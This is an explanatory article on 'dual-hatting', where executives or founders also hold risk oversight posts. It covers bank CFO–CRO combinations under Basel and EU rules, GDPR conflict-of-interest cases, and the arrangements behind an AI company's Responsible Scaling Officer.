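# Dual-hatting of risk oversight roles by founders and business executives

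## Risk oversight and what it means to hold two roles

In corporate governance, dual-hatting means holding both a role that drives a firm's business results and one that oversees its risks. In the older of the two leading examples, a bank's chief financial officer (CFO), who is responsible for accounts, budget, funding and financial targets, also serves as its chief risk officer (CRO), who heads risk management. The newer example comes from companies that build advanced AI systems, where a co-founder with a large part in running the business also decides whether a new model is safe enough to release.

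Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has such an arrangement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI systems, commits the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member who carries out the policy and approves relevant development and deployment decisions. In October 2024 the company announced, in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, that Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, would take over as RSO from Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief technology officer. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, also names Kaplan as the RSO in an undated guide to Anthropic's reporting channel.

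### What a risk oversight role does

Nearly everyone in a business manages some risk. Someone in a risk oversight role has the narrower job of setting or applying risk limits and reviewing risky decisions, normally other people's. They can object to those decisions or block them.

Risk oversight in a bank starts from its risk appetite, the amount and kinds of risk the bank is willing to take in pursuit of its plans. Under *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, the board decides this appetite together with senior management and the chief risk officer (CRO). Risk limits then divide the total among business lines and types of risk.

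Suppose a bank's board will accept a loss of up to $300 million on the bank's bonds if interest rates rise by two percentage points. The treasury, the department that invests the bank's spare funds, holds $2 billion of ten-year bonds. Such a rise would cut their value by very roughly 15%, so the treasury has already reached the limit. The treasurer wants to buy another $500 million because the bonds yield one percentage point more than the bank pays for the money, which would add $5 million a year in income. The purchase would raise the possible loss to about $375 million.

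A risk officer who reviews this proposal can refuse it, ask the treasurer to hedge the extra exposure, or escalate it to someone more senior, such as the chief executive or the board's risk committee. Escalation matters because someone can usually raise a limit, and much depends on who that person is and whose advice they act on.

In many banks the treasurer reports to the CFO. If the CFO is also the CRO, the same person answers for the target that the extra $5 million helps to meet and is supposed to guard the $300 million limit.

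AI developers do similar work but rely less on calculation. A company might decide in advance not to release a model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon unless the model's safeguards withstand expert attempts to break them. Someone then has to judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the safeguards held. Blocking here means holding back the release, or sometimes stopping the training of the next model.

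### The three lines model

The three lines model is the usual way to sort these jobs. The first line takes and manages risk, the second advises and challenges the first, and the third audits both. In the bond example, the treasurer belongs to the first line and the risk officer to the second. The third line is internal auditors, who might check months later whether the risk staff calculated the possible loss correctly and whether anyone told the board about a breach.

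Nobody seems to know exactly where the three lines of defense model came from. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that it originated in the military, sport or quality control, and says it was probably first used explicitly in 2003, in a report by the British financial regulator and in an academic paper. The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it.

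Schuett also proposed a way for an AI company to apply the model. Research leads and product managers make up the first line, where the executive in charge of product development or research, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer, is ultimately responsible. A risk management team under a CRO forms the second line, alongside legal and compliance staff who only advise. Internal audit is the third. If a research lead proposes to release an AI model, the risk team might ask whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities, and an auditor might later compare the decision with the written procedure. In 2022, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the medium-sized AI laboratories had adopted the model, and the laboratories usually had neither a risk management team nor an internal audit team.

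Anthropic's appointments stand out against that proposal because McCandlish and Kaplan served as RSO while holding the posts of chief technology officer and chief science officer, which Schuett puts at the top of the first line. The RSO post itself probably belongs partly to each line, whoever holds it. Much of the job is review and oversight, which fits the second line, but the RSO also approves deployments, and Schuett counts legal staff as second line only when they have no decision power.

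That may not be a defect, since opinions differ on how separate the first two lines must be. In the Basel Committee's version, the risk management function works independently from the first line, and banks face stricter expectations on combined posts than most other firms. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), whose version of the model is the best known, takes a looser view. In its revised paper, which dropped the word "defense" from the model's name, the IIA (2020) wrote that "First and second line roles may be blended or separated", and accepted that functions, teams "and even individuals" may have responsibilities of both kinds. The IIA explains in a footnote that the lines are meant to distinguish roles and are not units on an organisation chart. On this reading, a CFO–CRO does both first-line and second-line work, and the model by itself gives no reason to object.

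The IIA has since replaced that paper with a statement aimed mainly at boards, published on 8 July 2026 according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. The changes look modest. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary for an accounting firm, reports that the core structure remains. According to the summary, the second line should keep "sufficient organizational separation" to notice patterns and emerging risks, and the statement also covers overlapping responsibilities and safeguards. *The Three Lines in 2026* (Protecht, 2026) likewise found no material difference from 2020. Protecht sells risk management software but had no obvious reason to play down the changes.

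Before the IIA published its final text, the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and general counsel, urged it not to present overlap anywhere in the three lines as the default or expected structure. In its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026), the Society agreed that firms may combine responsibilities in practice, but worried that internal auditors who take on second-line work may end up reviewing their own work.

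The looser view makes it hard to say which CFOs are dual-hatted. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a commentary on the 2026 revision, Marks argues that the CFO and the finance department "definitely have both first- and second-line responsibilities". This is fair, since the IIA's 2013 paper gave financial control as an example of a second-line function, and any CFO who checks other departments' spending is doing some of it. But if that were enough for dual-hatting, almost every CFO would qualify and the term would be useless. The definition therefore requires a CFO to hold the second-line role, not just perform some second-line tasks. A CFO who checks expense claims while a separate CRO sets the limit on bond losses is not dual-hatted.

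Schuett looked for good studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk and found none, only some evidence that internal audit helps. A firm that departs from the model departs from common practice, but nobody has measured how much protection it gives up.

### Four forms of dual-hatting

**A business executive takes the risk post.** For example, a CFO also becomes CRO, or a chief science officer also becomes RSO. The executive already has targets to meet, staff to look after and usually a settled opinion about where the firm should go. This form is the easiest to detect because the firm normally announces both titles.

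**A risk head takes on business duties.** A bank might ask its CRO, with no change of title, to run the team that prices loans, or to lead the launch of a product that the CRO understands better than anyone else. The CRO can go from advising on the product, which is normal second-line work, to answering for its sales, which is a business duty, without anyone deciding on the change. The IIA describes the same kind of change among auditors. A chief audit executive, the head of internal audit, sometimes takes over decisions about legal compliance or company-wide risk management because the work calls for similar skills. In the IIA's view, the audit function is then no longer independent of those activities.

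**A founder keeps the final safety decision, even without a risk title.** Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the RSO together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it, although the board must also approve in some cases. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a founder, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he writes of grappling with the technology's benefits and risks "along with my co-founders" since the company began. Kaplan, the RSO, is also a founder.

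Founders differ from hired executives in ways that an organisation chart does not show. They often own a large stake, they chose many of the people around them, and colleagues may find them hard to contradict. A founder with the final word can stop a release as well as push one through. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

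**An executive sits on the committee that oversees that executive.** Chief executives often belong to the board. The IIA notes that they may chair it in some jurisdictions, while the Basel Committee says that some countries forbid them to chair it or to sit on it at all. Board membership alone is too common to count as dual-hatting, but membership does count when the body's job is to judge the risks of the executive's own decisions, as when a chief executive joins a board committee that reviews the safety of the company's launches. The executive has only one vote there, so other members can still object, but they may depend on that executive for their facts. Schuett, drawing on earlier research into the three lines, observes that outside directors work part-time and rely heavily on what executives tell them.

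One person can combine several of these forms. For example, a founder who runs research, holds the risk title and sits on the board's safety committee would combine three.

### Reporting to an executive is a different arrangement

A CRO who reports to the CFO is not dual-hatted, and neither is the CFO. People confuse this arrangement with dual-hatting because in both a business executive has power over risk work.

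In the $500 million bond example, a separate risk officer working under the CFO could write a memo warning that the purchase would break the limit. The CFO could overrule the officer, and might hold the memo against them when setting bonuses. But there would be a written record of the objection, and two people would have considered the same facts and disagreed. A CFO who is also the CRO may have the same doubt and tell no one. If the separate officer also has a direct line to the board, they can raise the disagreement there. Schuett recommends that an AI company's CRO report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the IIA regards a direct line from the CRO to the board as fully consistent with its model.

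A separate risk officer can also be weak. The IIA concedes that the second line is "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines". A risk officer whose pay and promotion depend on the CFO may learn not to put concerns in writing. Remedies such as pay rules and access to the board can protect that officer, but they require the risk role to be held by someone other than the executive.

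The two arrangements also tend to occur together, at adjacent levels of the organization. When a CFO also becomes CRO, the risk department's analysts report to the executive whose plans they examine. They can still object, but that executive decides what to do with their objections.

A person who holds both roles has authority and knowledge. Critics of the three lines model, as Schuett summarises them, say that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line and may see only what the first line chooses to show them. A CFO who built the funding plan or a scientist who directed the research behind a model does not have these problems. But the combined role may lack independent challenge, which is questioning by someone who did not make the decision, does not gain from it and can be heard. A director or supervisor assessing a combined role therefore has to ask who else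 could object, whether that person would know enough to do so, and whether anyone would have to listen before the bank buys the bonds or the company releases the model.

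## How to find out whether two roles conflict

Job titles alone do not show whether two roles conflict. A CFO who takes the CRO post may find that the treasury reports to someone else and that few of their own decisions come up for review. A CRO who has drifted into pricing loans may review their own prices every week. An assessor therefore has to compare the two jobs decision by decision, in this order:

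1. List the duties and decision rights of each role, meaning everything the holder may approve, refuse or change. Start with job descriptions and committee rules, then look at a dozen recent decisions, which often reveal powers that nobody wrote down.
2. Mark each decision that the person makes in one role and reviews in the other. In the bond example, this is the $500 million purchase.
3. Mark each target, bonus or shareholding that the review could affect. In the same example, this is the CFO's profit target.
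4. Ask who else sees the evidence. This means the loss calculation itself, since a board that receives only the CFO's summary cannot tell what the CFO left out.
5. Ask who can overrule the holder, and whether that person would ever have a reason to look.

It is easy to overrate the chief executive's power to overrule risk decisions. When a risk officer refuses something, the person who wanted it will probably complain to the chief executive, so refusals tend to get a second look. An approval gives that person no reason to complain. If the CFO approves their own bond purchase, the chief executive's power to overrule them does little unless someone else brings the purchase up.

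Past jobs belong on the list too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), in its guidance on privacy officers in the EU's own institutions, warns of a conflict when an officer deals with data processing they used to help run. A CRO promoted from head of lending would have the same problem with loans made while they held that job, though it fades as borrowers repay them. Appraisals matter even where no bonus depends on them. The EDPS notes that part-time officers may feel a tension when managers appraise them mainly on their other work, and a CFO–CRO whom the board judges mostly on profit is in a similar position.

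### Self-review and self-interest

Comparing decisions in this way reveals self-review, and looking at targets and shareholdings reveals self-interest. The usual definitions come from the international ethics code for accountants, including auditors (International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA, 2025). The code defines a self-interest threat as the danger that "a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence" someone's judgement or behaviour, and a self-review threat as the danger that someone will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work on which they now rely.

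The code's definition of self-review includes reviewing a colleague's earlier work. That is too broad for a risk post, because a CRO mostly reviews colleagues' work. Here, self-review means judging only one's own decisions or work.

IESBA gives the example of an accountant who does the feasibility study for a takeover and then decides how to account for the takeover. Its examples of self-interest include taking part in an employer's bonus scheme.

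A self-review conflict can exist without a self-interest conflict, and vice versa. Suppose a risk analyst on a fixed salary builds a model that predicts how many borrowers will default, and a year later the bank asks the same analyst whether the model works. The answer won't change the analyst's pay, but saying no means finding fault with their own work. Pride might count as an "other interest", but no pay rule would remove it. A safety officer at an AI company who had no part in training a model, but owns shares that would rise on its release, has a self-interest conflict without a self-review conflict.

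The difference matters because fixing one conflict can leave the other in place. A bank can stop tying a CFO–CRO's bonus to profit, but that person will still review their own funding plan. An AI company can recruit a safety officer from outside but still pay them largely in shares.

An honest person can have either conflict. IESBA warns that unconscious bias also affects judgement, and its examples include confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief. The code also covers threats from promoting an employer's position too hard, growing too close to colleagues and coming under pressure. A separate CRO can face all of these threats too, so they are less useful for deciding whether to combine the posts.

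Some conflicts are more serious than others. Under IESBA's guidance, the more direct the connection between the work and the matter on which interests clash, the less likely the threat is to be acceptable. Almost every risk decision at a bank eventually affects profit, and so affects a CFO's bonus a little. The connection is more direct for an estimate of loan losses, which affects this year's profit immediately and by its full amount.

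### The test in data protection law

European privacy law has the most developed legal test for combined posts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and monitors compliance with it. Article 38(6) allows the officer to have other tasks, but the organisation must ensure that these do not "result in a conflict of interests". The regulation does not define this phrase.

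The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's rule against conflicts of interest for data protection officers in a dispute at a German company, X-FAB Dresden. An employee known in the case as FC chaired the works council, the elected staff body, and in 2015 also became data protection officer. The privacy regulator in the state of Thuringia objected, the company removed FC from that post in December 2017, and FC sued.

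In the resulting judgment, *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU found no fundamental incompatibility between a data protection officer's duties and other work. But the officer must not be given work that would result in him or her "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal ...", because the officer has to review these independently. National courts must decide case by case whether a job would have that result, considering the organisation's structure and policies as well as the law.

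The case then went back to Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), which ruled against FC four months later in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023). A works council decides which employee data to request and how to use them. Its chair takes part in those decisions and also represents the council externally. The judges left open whether an ordinary council member would also be barred.

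The Bundesarbeitsgericht also held that not every conflict justifies removal. A data protection officer employed by the firm has to monitor every employee's workplace, including their own, and review the results of their own advice. The conflict must be strong enough to call the officer's independence into question. The court found that this is generally the case when the other job gives the officer a shaping influence over data processing. This threshold seems sensible for risk posts as well. A CRO who reviews the bank's fraud controls also reviews the controls on their own expenses, and few people would call that a serious conflict.

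Regulators have fined companies that broke the rule. The Berlin DPA's press release *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022) reports the largest fine described here, €525,000. The Berlin regulator fined a subsidiary of an online retail group because its data protection officer was also managing director of two service companies in the group. Those companies processed personal data on the subsidiary's behalf, so the officer had to monitor businesses that he ran. The regulator had warned the subsidiary in 2021, found the arrangement still in place a year later, and took the deliberate delay into account when setting the amount. The fine was not yet final when the regulator announced it.

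Regulators have also fined smaller firms. According to Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO*, the Austrian regulator fined a diagnostic laboratory with about 200 employees €5,000 for appointing its managing director as data protection officer.

The closest case to one involving a risk role comes from Belgium. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the Belgian regulator fined a bank €75,000 in December 2021 because its data protection officer also ran the operational risk, information risk and special investigations departments. The bank argued that these were second-line departments, which only supervise, set frameworks and carry out controls, so their head decided nothing about how the bank used personal data. The regulator disagreed because the departments processed a good deal of personal data for their own work, and their head decided why and how.

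The regulator also held that the head determined how the bank's first-line business processed data, because supervising that business meant using its data. This second finding is harder to accept, because it comes close to treating all supervision as decision-making. But the first finding is enough to answer the bank, and it shows that the head of a second-line department can still make decisions that need an independent review.

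Alston & Bird add that the regulator fined the bank even though it treated the absence of harm to customers as a mitigating circumstance. ING Belgium confirmed to the trade magazine Computable that it was the bank. In 2020 the same regulator had fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer was also director of audit, risk and compliance, according to CMS's *Data Protection Officers Avoiding a Conflict of Interest*.

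Such combinations remain common despite the fines. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published a survey of organisations and their officers (EDPB, 2024). In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents placed the officer in top management, and a median of 17% reported that the officer takes part in decisions on data processing. Respondents may have interpreted some questions differently, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

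### Applying the test to risk posts

Article 38(6) covers only data protection officers, so nobody could use it to remove a CFO from a CRO post. In its 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' group that preceded the European Data Protection Board, listed the CFO among the posts that may conflict with the data protection officer's. The group was considering personal data, not loans or bonds, so its list does little to settle whether a CFO can also serve as CRO. Its advice to identify incompatible posts in advance applies more easily to risk oversight, since a board can discuss a list more calmly before it has a candidate.

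The test needs some adjustment for CROs, because a data protection officer advises and monitors, while a CRO also sets limits and can block decisions. Applied literally, the test would disqualify every CRO, since the EDPS regards making the officer responsible for compliance as a conflict in itself, on the grounds that it would amount to giving the officer decision-making authority.

A narrower rule carries over. A person who reviews an activity in a risk role should not set its aims or methods in their other job. A CFO who decides that the treasury should earn more by buying ten-year bonds sets both the aim and the method. On the face of it, so does a chief science officer who chooses which models to build and how to train them, and then judges as RSO whether they are safe enough to release. As in the X-FAB case, whether the roles conflict would depend on who really makes those choices.

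The GDPR test also leaves out financial interests. The EDPS distinguishes conflicts between roles from those covered by the EU's staff rules, which concern personal interests such as family and finances. A privacy officer with a large shareholding and no operating job might therefore pass the test. That result would be strange for a risk officer who can stop a $500 million purchase or the release of an AI model, so anyone assessing a risk post has to check for self-interest separately.

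### A CFO–CRO, task by task

The table applies the procedure to a medium-sized bank whose treasury reports to the CFO. In the table, loan-loss provisions are amounts that a bank deducts from profit to cover loans it expects to go bad. Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay depositors and lenders on time. A stress test estimates what the bank would lose in, say, a severe recession.

| Task as CFO | Task as CRO | Self-review | Self-interest | Overlap |
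|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the earnings target | Challenge loan-loss provisions | Yes, if finance prepares the estimate | Strong | Serious |
| Plan the bank's funding | Set and enforce liquidity limits | Yes | Strong, since riskier funding is often cheaper | Serious |
| Propose dividends and capital levels | Run stress tests | Yes | Strong | Serious |
| Direct bond purchases and hedging | Enforce market-risk limits | Yes | Strong | Serious |
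| Set departments' budgets | Say how many risk staff the bank needs | Yes | Moderate | Moderate, worse in a year of cost cuts |
| No part in lending decisions | Review large loans | No | Weak | Usually harmless |
| Prepare the accounts | Prepare risk reports for the board | Some, through shared data | Weak | Usually harmless |
| Pay invoices and file tax returns | Review controls against fraud and error | Yes, on a small scale | Weak | Harmless if auditors check |

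Even an honest person can make a bad judgment about provisions. Suppose the bank has $10 billion of loans. The finance department expects to lose 1.0% of that, while a gloomier but equally defensible forecast of unemployment gives 1.2%. The gloomier forecast adds $20 million to provisions and lowers pre-tax profit by the same amount. If the bank is on course to beat its profit target by $15 million, switching to the gloomier forecast would make the CFO miss the target.

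IESBA's examples of misconduct include choosing estimates to misrepresent profit, and using unrealistic estimates to make a financial institution appear to meet its capital requirement. In this example, nobody has to commit misconduct like this. Both forecasts are reasonable, but the person choosing between them has no one to argue for the one they reject.

Funding works in a similar way. If the bank can borrow $1 billion for three months at 4% or for two years at 4.5%, the shorter loan saves $5 million a year, but the bank has to refinance it every three months, perhaps during a panic. A liquidity limit is meant to keep the bank from relying too heavily on short-term loans to save money. A CFO who wants to pay a $100 million dividend needs the stress test to show that enough capital would remain afterwards. If the CFO is also the CRO, the same person can choose how severe the test's hypothetical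 recession is.

People sometimes worry too much about the harmless rows. Using the same data for the accounts and the risk reports can help, because the board does not have to reconcile two versions, although any error will appear in both. The lending department proposes large loans and the CRO reviews them. A CRO who is also CFO brings only an added general interest in profit, which a separate CRO with a profit-based bonus would share.

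### The objection that a CFO is not a risk-taker

A defender of the arrangement could object that CFOs do not take risks. They neither lend nor trade, and much of their work is checking other people's numbers. On this view, someone who is both CFO and CRO merely holds two control jobs.

The objection is right about lending but wrong about funding, capital and hedging, at least where the treasury reports to the CFO. In such a bank, a CFO who borrows for three months and buys ten-year bonds has taken a large risk without making a loan. Even a CFO with no treasury has a profit target that lower provisions would help to meet. The Belgian bank made a similar defence, which failed because the regulator looked at what the officer's departments actually decided.

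The objection is stronger at a bank where the treasurer reports to the chief executive and a credit committee sets provisions without the CFO's vote. An assessor there might find only one serious overlap, over dividends and stress tests, instead of the four in the table. But the Basel Committee's general ban on dual-hatting does not depend on the number of overlaps.

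## What banking rules allow

The Basel Committee's ban on dual-hatting by CROs appears in its guidance on the sixth of its 13 principles of bank governance. Under that principle, a bank should have an independent risk management function headed by a CRO, "with sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board".

The Basel Committee says the chief risk officer (CRO) should have duties distinct from other executive functions, and should not run business lines or revenue-generating functions or answer for their financial results. It also says there should be "no 'dual hatting'", so the chief operating officer, CFO, chief auditor or any "other senior manager" should "in principle not also serve as the CRO". The list does not name the chief executive, but the guidance elsewhere treats that post as part of senior management.

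The limit on business duties and the ban on second titles overlap, but each covers cases the other doesn't. A CRO who takes over the team that prices loans breaks the limit on business duties without acquiring a second title. The ban on second titles includes the chief auditor, who earns the bank no revenue, presumably because auditors have to audit the risk department's work. So a CFO who argues that finance doesn't generate revenue has addressed only the limit on business duties, not the ban on second titles.

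A footnote allows exceptions where dual-hatting is "unavoidable", for example in smaller banks that lack the resources to appoint a different person to each role. The combined roles should then "be compatible and should not weaken checks and balances". The Committee's only example is a CRO who also takes the lead on a particular type of risk, which is a mild case because both jobs belong to the second line. Nothing in the footnote rules out or supports a CFO–CRO at a small bank.

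The Committee is also wary of CROs who approve individual deals. Some CROs sit on the committee that approves loans. If a CRO votes for a $30 million loan to a hotel developer and the developer starts missing payments a year later, the CRO has to warn the board about a loan that the CRO approved. Some banks therefore give the CRO a veto but no vote in favour. This may help less than it seems to, because a CRO who didn't veto a loan will still find it awkward to criticise.

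### How the ban became stricter

The Basel Committee published its first governance guidance in 1999. It revised the guidance in 2006, and again after the financial crisis exposed failures that included weak board oversight and inadequate risk management. The resulting *Principles for enhancing corporate governance* (2010) already contained a softer ban on dual-hatting, under which, "at least in large banks", there "generally should be no 'dual hatting'".

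The current text drops both of those qualifications but adds the words "in principle". It also narrows the exception, which in the 2010 footnote covered cases where dual-hatting "does occur" and now covers cases where it is "unavoidable". A bank that had combined the posts for convenience could perhaps have relied on the older wording, but now it has to explain why it had no choice.

Two other changes affect combined posts. Under the 2010 guidance, the CRO could report to the chief executive or another senior manager, as long as the CRO also had direct access to the board. Under the current guidance, the CRO should report directly to the board or its risk committee. The Committee still sees benefits in moving staff between business and risk jobs, as it did in 2010, but now warns that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run or helped to approve. The European Data Protection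 Supervisor has the same concern about privacy officers' past jobs.

A footnote in the 2010 text may explain why the CFO is on the list. It says the CFO or the treasury may be mainly responsible for planning the bank's capital, but the risk management function should monitor the bank's capital and liquidity and be able to explain them. A CFO who was also the CRO would therefore be monitoring their own plan.

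The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced the 2010 text. Its main additions concerned the board's oversight of risk and the work of the three lines of defence. The opening of its risk management principle, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015), is unchanged in the consolidated guidelines that the Committee published on 1 January 2026.

### From guidance to binding rules

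None of these principles binds a bank directly. *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), an official summary from the Financial Stability Institute, says each country's authorities should apply them as they see fit because legal systems differ so much.

The table compares the Committee's wording with four sets of rules. The EU wording comes from Directive (EU) 2024/1619, which amended Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU's main law on bank governance. Better Regulation's *Chief Risk Officer* (2015) reproduces the Irish rule, and the Bahraini rule comes from the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook (2018). The American entry relies on the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) summary of guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

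| Rule | Basic requirement | Room for a combined post |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee guidance | "There should be no 'dual hatting'" | Where "unavoidable", if the roles are compatible and checks and balances stay intact |
| EU directive | Heads of control functions are "independent senior managers with distinct responsibility" | In smaller or simpler banks, "another senior person" may do the job, "provided that there is no conflict of interest" |
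| Ireland | The CRO has "distinct responsibility for the risk management function" | In some smaller banks, "another pre-approval control function may fulfil that role", with the Central Bank's prior approval |
| Bahrain | "there must be no 'dual hatting'" | Branches of foreign banks may outsource risk management to a regional or head office |
| US (OCC guidelines) | A written framework for "front line units, independent risk management, and internal audit" | Most banks with less than $50 billion in assets fall outside the guidelines |

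Bahrain copied the Committee's text almost word for word but changed "should" to "must". Another Central Bank of Bahrain rule bars the CRO from having any approval authority related to business lines, which seems to rule out a vote on the hotel loan.

Before the 2024 directive, the EU rule covered only the head of risk management and already let another senior person do the job if there was no conflict of interest, according to the text reproduced by the Italian bank Mediobanca. The directive extends this to the head of compliance, adds conditions about skills and time, and forbids banks to combine internal audit with anything else. Member states had to write it into national law by 10 January 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1619* (2024).

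The new text also requires control functions to be independent of senior management and of the board's executive members, and a CFO who is also CRO normally belongs to at least one of those groups. Read strictly, the requirement could rule out every CFO and limit the exception to people such as the head of compliance. But the exception covers a senior person who "performs other tasks within the institution", which is broad enough to include a CFO, so a bank could argue that its CFO qualifies.

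The directive also bars the chair of a bank's supervisory body from serving as its chief executive at the same time. The European Banking Federation says the directive does not stop the chair from holding other executive roles. If that is right, the directive leaves those combinations to national law.

### How a small bank may combine posts

Proportionality is the rule that small or simple firms may meet a requirement in a less demanding way. For the Basel Committee, it means both reasonable adjustments for lower-risk banks and more vigilance towards complex ones.

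Suppose an EU bank has 90 employees and €900 million in assets, mostly local mortgages. It has a CFO who runs the treasury, a head of compliance and a head of internal audit, but no chief risk officer. The chief executive wants one of these three to take that role as well.

The bank first has to show that the "nature, scale and complexity" of its activities do not justify a separate person. The directive sets no asset threshold, and a mortgage lender might qualify where a derivatives dealer of the same size would not. Irish law also bars any bank that the Central Bank has designated as "High Impact" from using the exception, however simple its business is.

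The directive bars the head of internal audit from also serving as head of risk. The head of compliance is the easiest choice, and probably the one the legislators had in mind, since they require the person to have enough time for "both control functions". A CFO must meet the condition about conflicts of interest, which Article 76 does not define. The GDPR sets nearly the same condition for data protection officers, and the Court of Justice interpreted it in the X-FAB case. That ruling does not bind bank supervisors, but it is natural to ask here too whether the person would be overseeing their own decisions. A CFO who decides how the bank funds itself and also enforces its liquidity limits would probably fail that test.

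The bank could try to keep the CFO as a candidate by moving the treasury to someone else, but in a bank of 90 people, the chief executive may be the only other suitable person.

The candidate also needs the skills and the time, and someone with no conflict of interest may still lack one or the other. For example, a head of compliance who knows money laundering law thoroughly may be unable to tell whether a stress test assumes a severe enough fall in house prices.

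Who must approve a combined post depends on the country. Article 76 does not itself require the supervisor's advance approval, but an Irish bank must get prior approval from the Central Bank. Irish law also limits candidates to people who already hold "pre-approval control functions", which are posts listed in regulations. Under the Basel guidance, the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal in any case. Under the EU directive, a bank cannot remove the head of a control function without the prior agreement of the board in its supervisory role.

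The directive requires a bank to keep a written statement of duties for every senior manager and other key post, along with a map of reporting lines and responsibilities. The supervisor can demand these documents at any time after the appointment. They help the supervisor compare the CFO's decisions with the CRO's, but they don't cover unwritten powers.

The penalties are large for a bank of this size. Member states must allow fines of up to 10% of annual net turnover on a bank that lacks the governance arrangements its supervisor requires. If the example bank has a net turnover of €25 million, the maximum is €2.5 million. The supervisor can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover, here about €3,400, for each day the breach continues, for up to six months. Individuals responsible for the breach face fines of up to €5 million and a temporary ban from such posts. Supervisors can also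 order a bank to end the breach, which would probably be enough in most cases.

The Basel guidance says that more than one person should take key management decisions, even in smaller banks. If a bank qualifies for every exception and makes its CFO the CRO, someone else still has to agree to a key decision such as a large bond purchase, and that person needs to understand it.

A small bank that belongs to a larger group may not need a combined post. Bahrain lets the local branch of a foreign bank use the risk staff of its regional or head office. The EU is also applying a lighter regime to a smaller class of foreign banks' branches, which must have control functions but need separate heads for them only if the supervisor requires it. Staff at a distant head office may know less about local borrowers, but they do not share the branch manager's targets.

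### How many banks combine the posts

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of CROs who hold a second title. *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer?* (Stewart, 2026) reports the nearest figures, from a survey of American banks by the trade magazine *Bank Director*. Only 54% of the banks had a CRO. The share was 61% among banks with $1 billion to $5 billion in assets and 96% among those with $5 billion to $10 billion.

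The other 46% of banks are not necessarily dual-hatted. Stewart writes that some banks are too small to afford a CRO and give the duties to other staff. A compliance manager can take them on without involving anyone who has business targets, but if they go to the CFO, the bank has the arrangement that the Basel Committee warns against, and it is harder to see because nobody holds the CRO title.

The survey is more helpful on what "unavoidable" means. A recruiter quoted by Stewart says that banks usually start to consider hiring a dedicated CRO as they approach $1 billion in assets, and that the need grows as they approach $10 billion. A bank with $300 million in assets can plausibly say that it cannot afford one, but a bank with $8 billion would have to explain why nearly all of its peers can. The argument would be even harder to make for the medium-sized bank used earlier to compare the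 CFO's and CRO's tasks, which had $10 billion in loans alone.

CROs may take on operating duties more often than they hold a second title, and a bank's list of executives would not show those duties. In the same survey, 24% of respondents said that the chief information officer reported to the CRO, and 21% said that the chief credit officer did. A CRO who manages the chief information officer is responsible both for keeping the bank's computer systems running and for judging how likely they are to fail.

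The survey also found that 81% of CROs reported directly to the chief executive, whereas the Basel Committee now prefers that they report to the board. Some of those CROs may report to both. American regulators have been less strict. *Governance for Strengthened Risk Management* (2012), from the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, describes a Federal Reserve proposal under which the CRO of a large institution would have reported directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

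### The industry's objection to uniform rules

Banks have long complained that regulators design governance rules for the largest institutions and then apply them to everyone. The IIF argued in 2012 that "one-size-fits-all" requirements, which ignore a firm's structure and business model, are less likely to improve risk governance than proportionate ones. In a later IIF letter to the Basel Committee, Portilla (2015) wrote that the best structure for a large, complex institution might not suit a smaller bank. *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance under CRD VI* (A&O Shearman, 2025) reports that the European Banking Authority drafted new guidelines to reflect the 2024 directive. The European savings banks' association, ESBG, said in 2025 that the draft added obligations that went beyond the directive, and asked for a simpler approach for small banks.

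The objection is reasonable for small banks, but it gives little support to a large bank that wants to combine the CFO and CRO roles. The IIF itself recommended that the CRO be independent of line business management. In a 12-page letter, Portilla requested changes to dozens of paragraphs but welcomed the principle on risk management and did not ask the Committee to drop or soften the ban on dual-hatting.

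Supervisors have accepted part of the industry's case. The law firm Debevoise noted in *Basel Committee 2015 Corporate Governance Principles* (2015) that the final text appeared to respond to some industry comments. For example, the IIF wanted the guidance to describe the CRO as supporting the board's oversight of risk appetite, and the current text does so in similar words. But the Committee kept a footnote about moving staff between business and risk jobs that the IIF wanted to delete. On size, supervisors reply that the rules are already flexible, through the footnote on unavoidable cases and the instruction to apply every principle in proportion.

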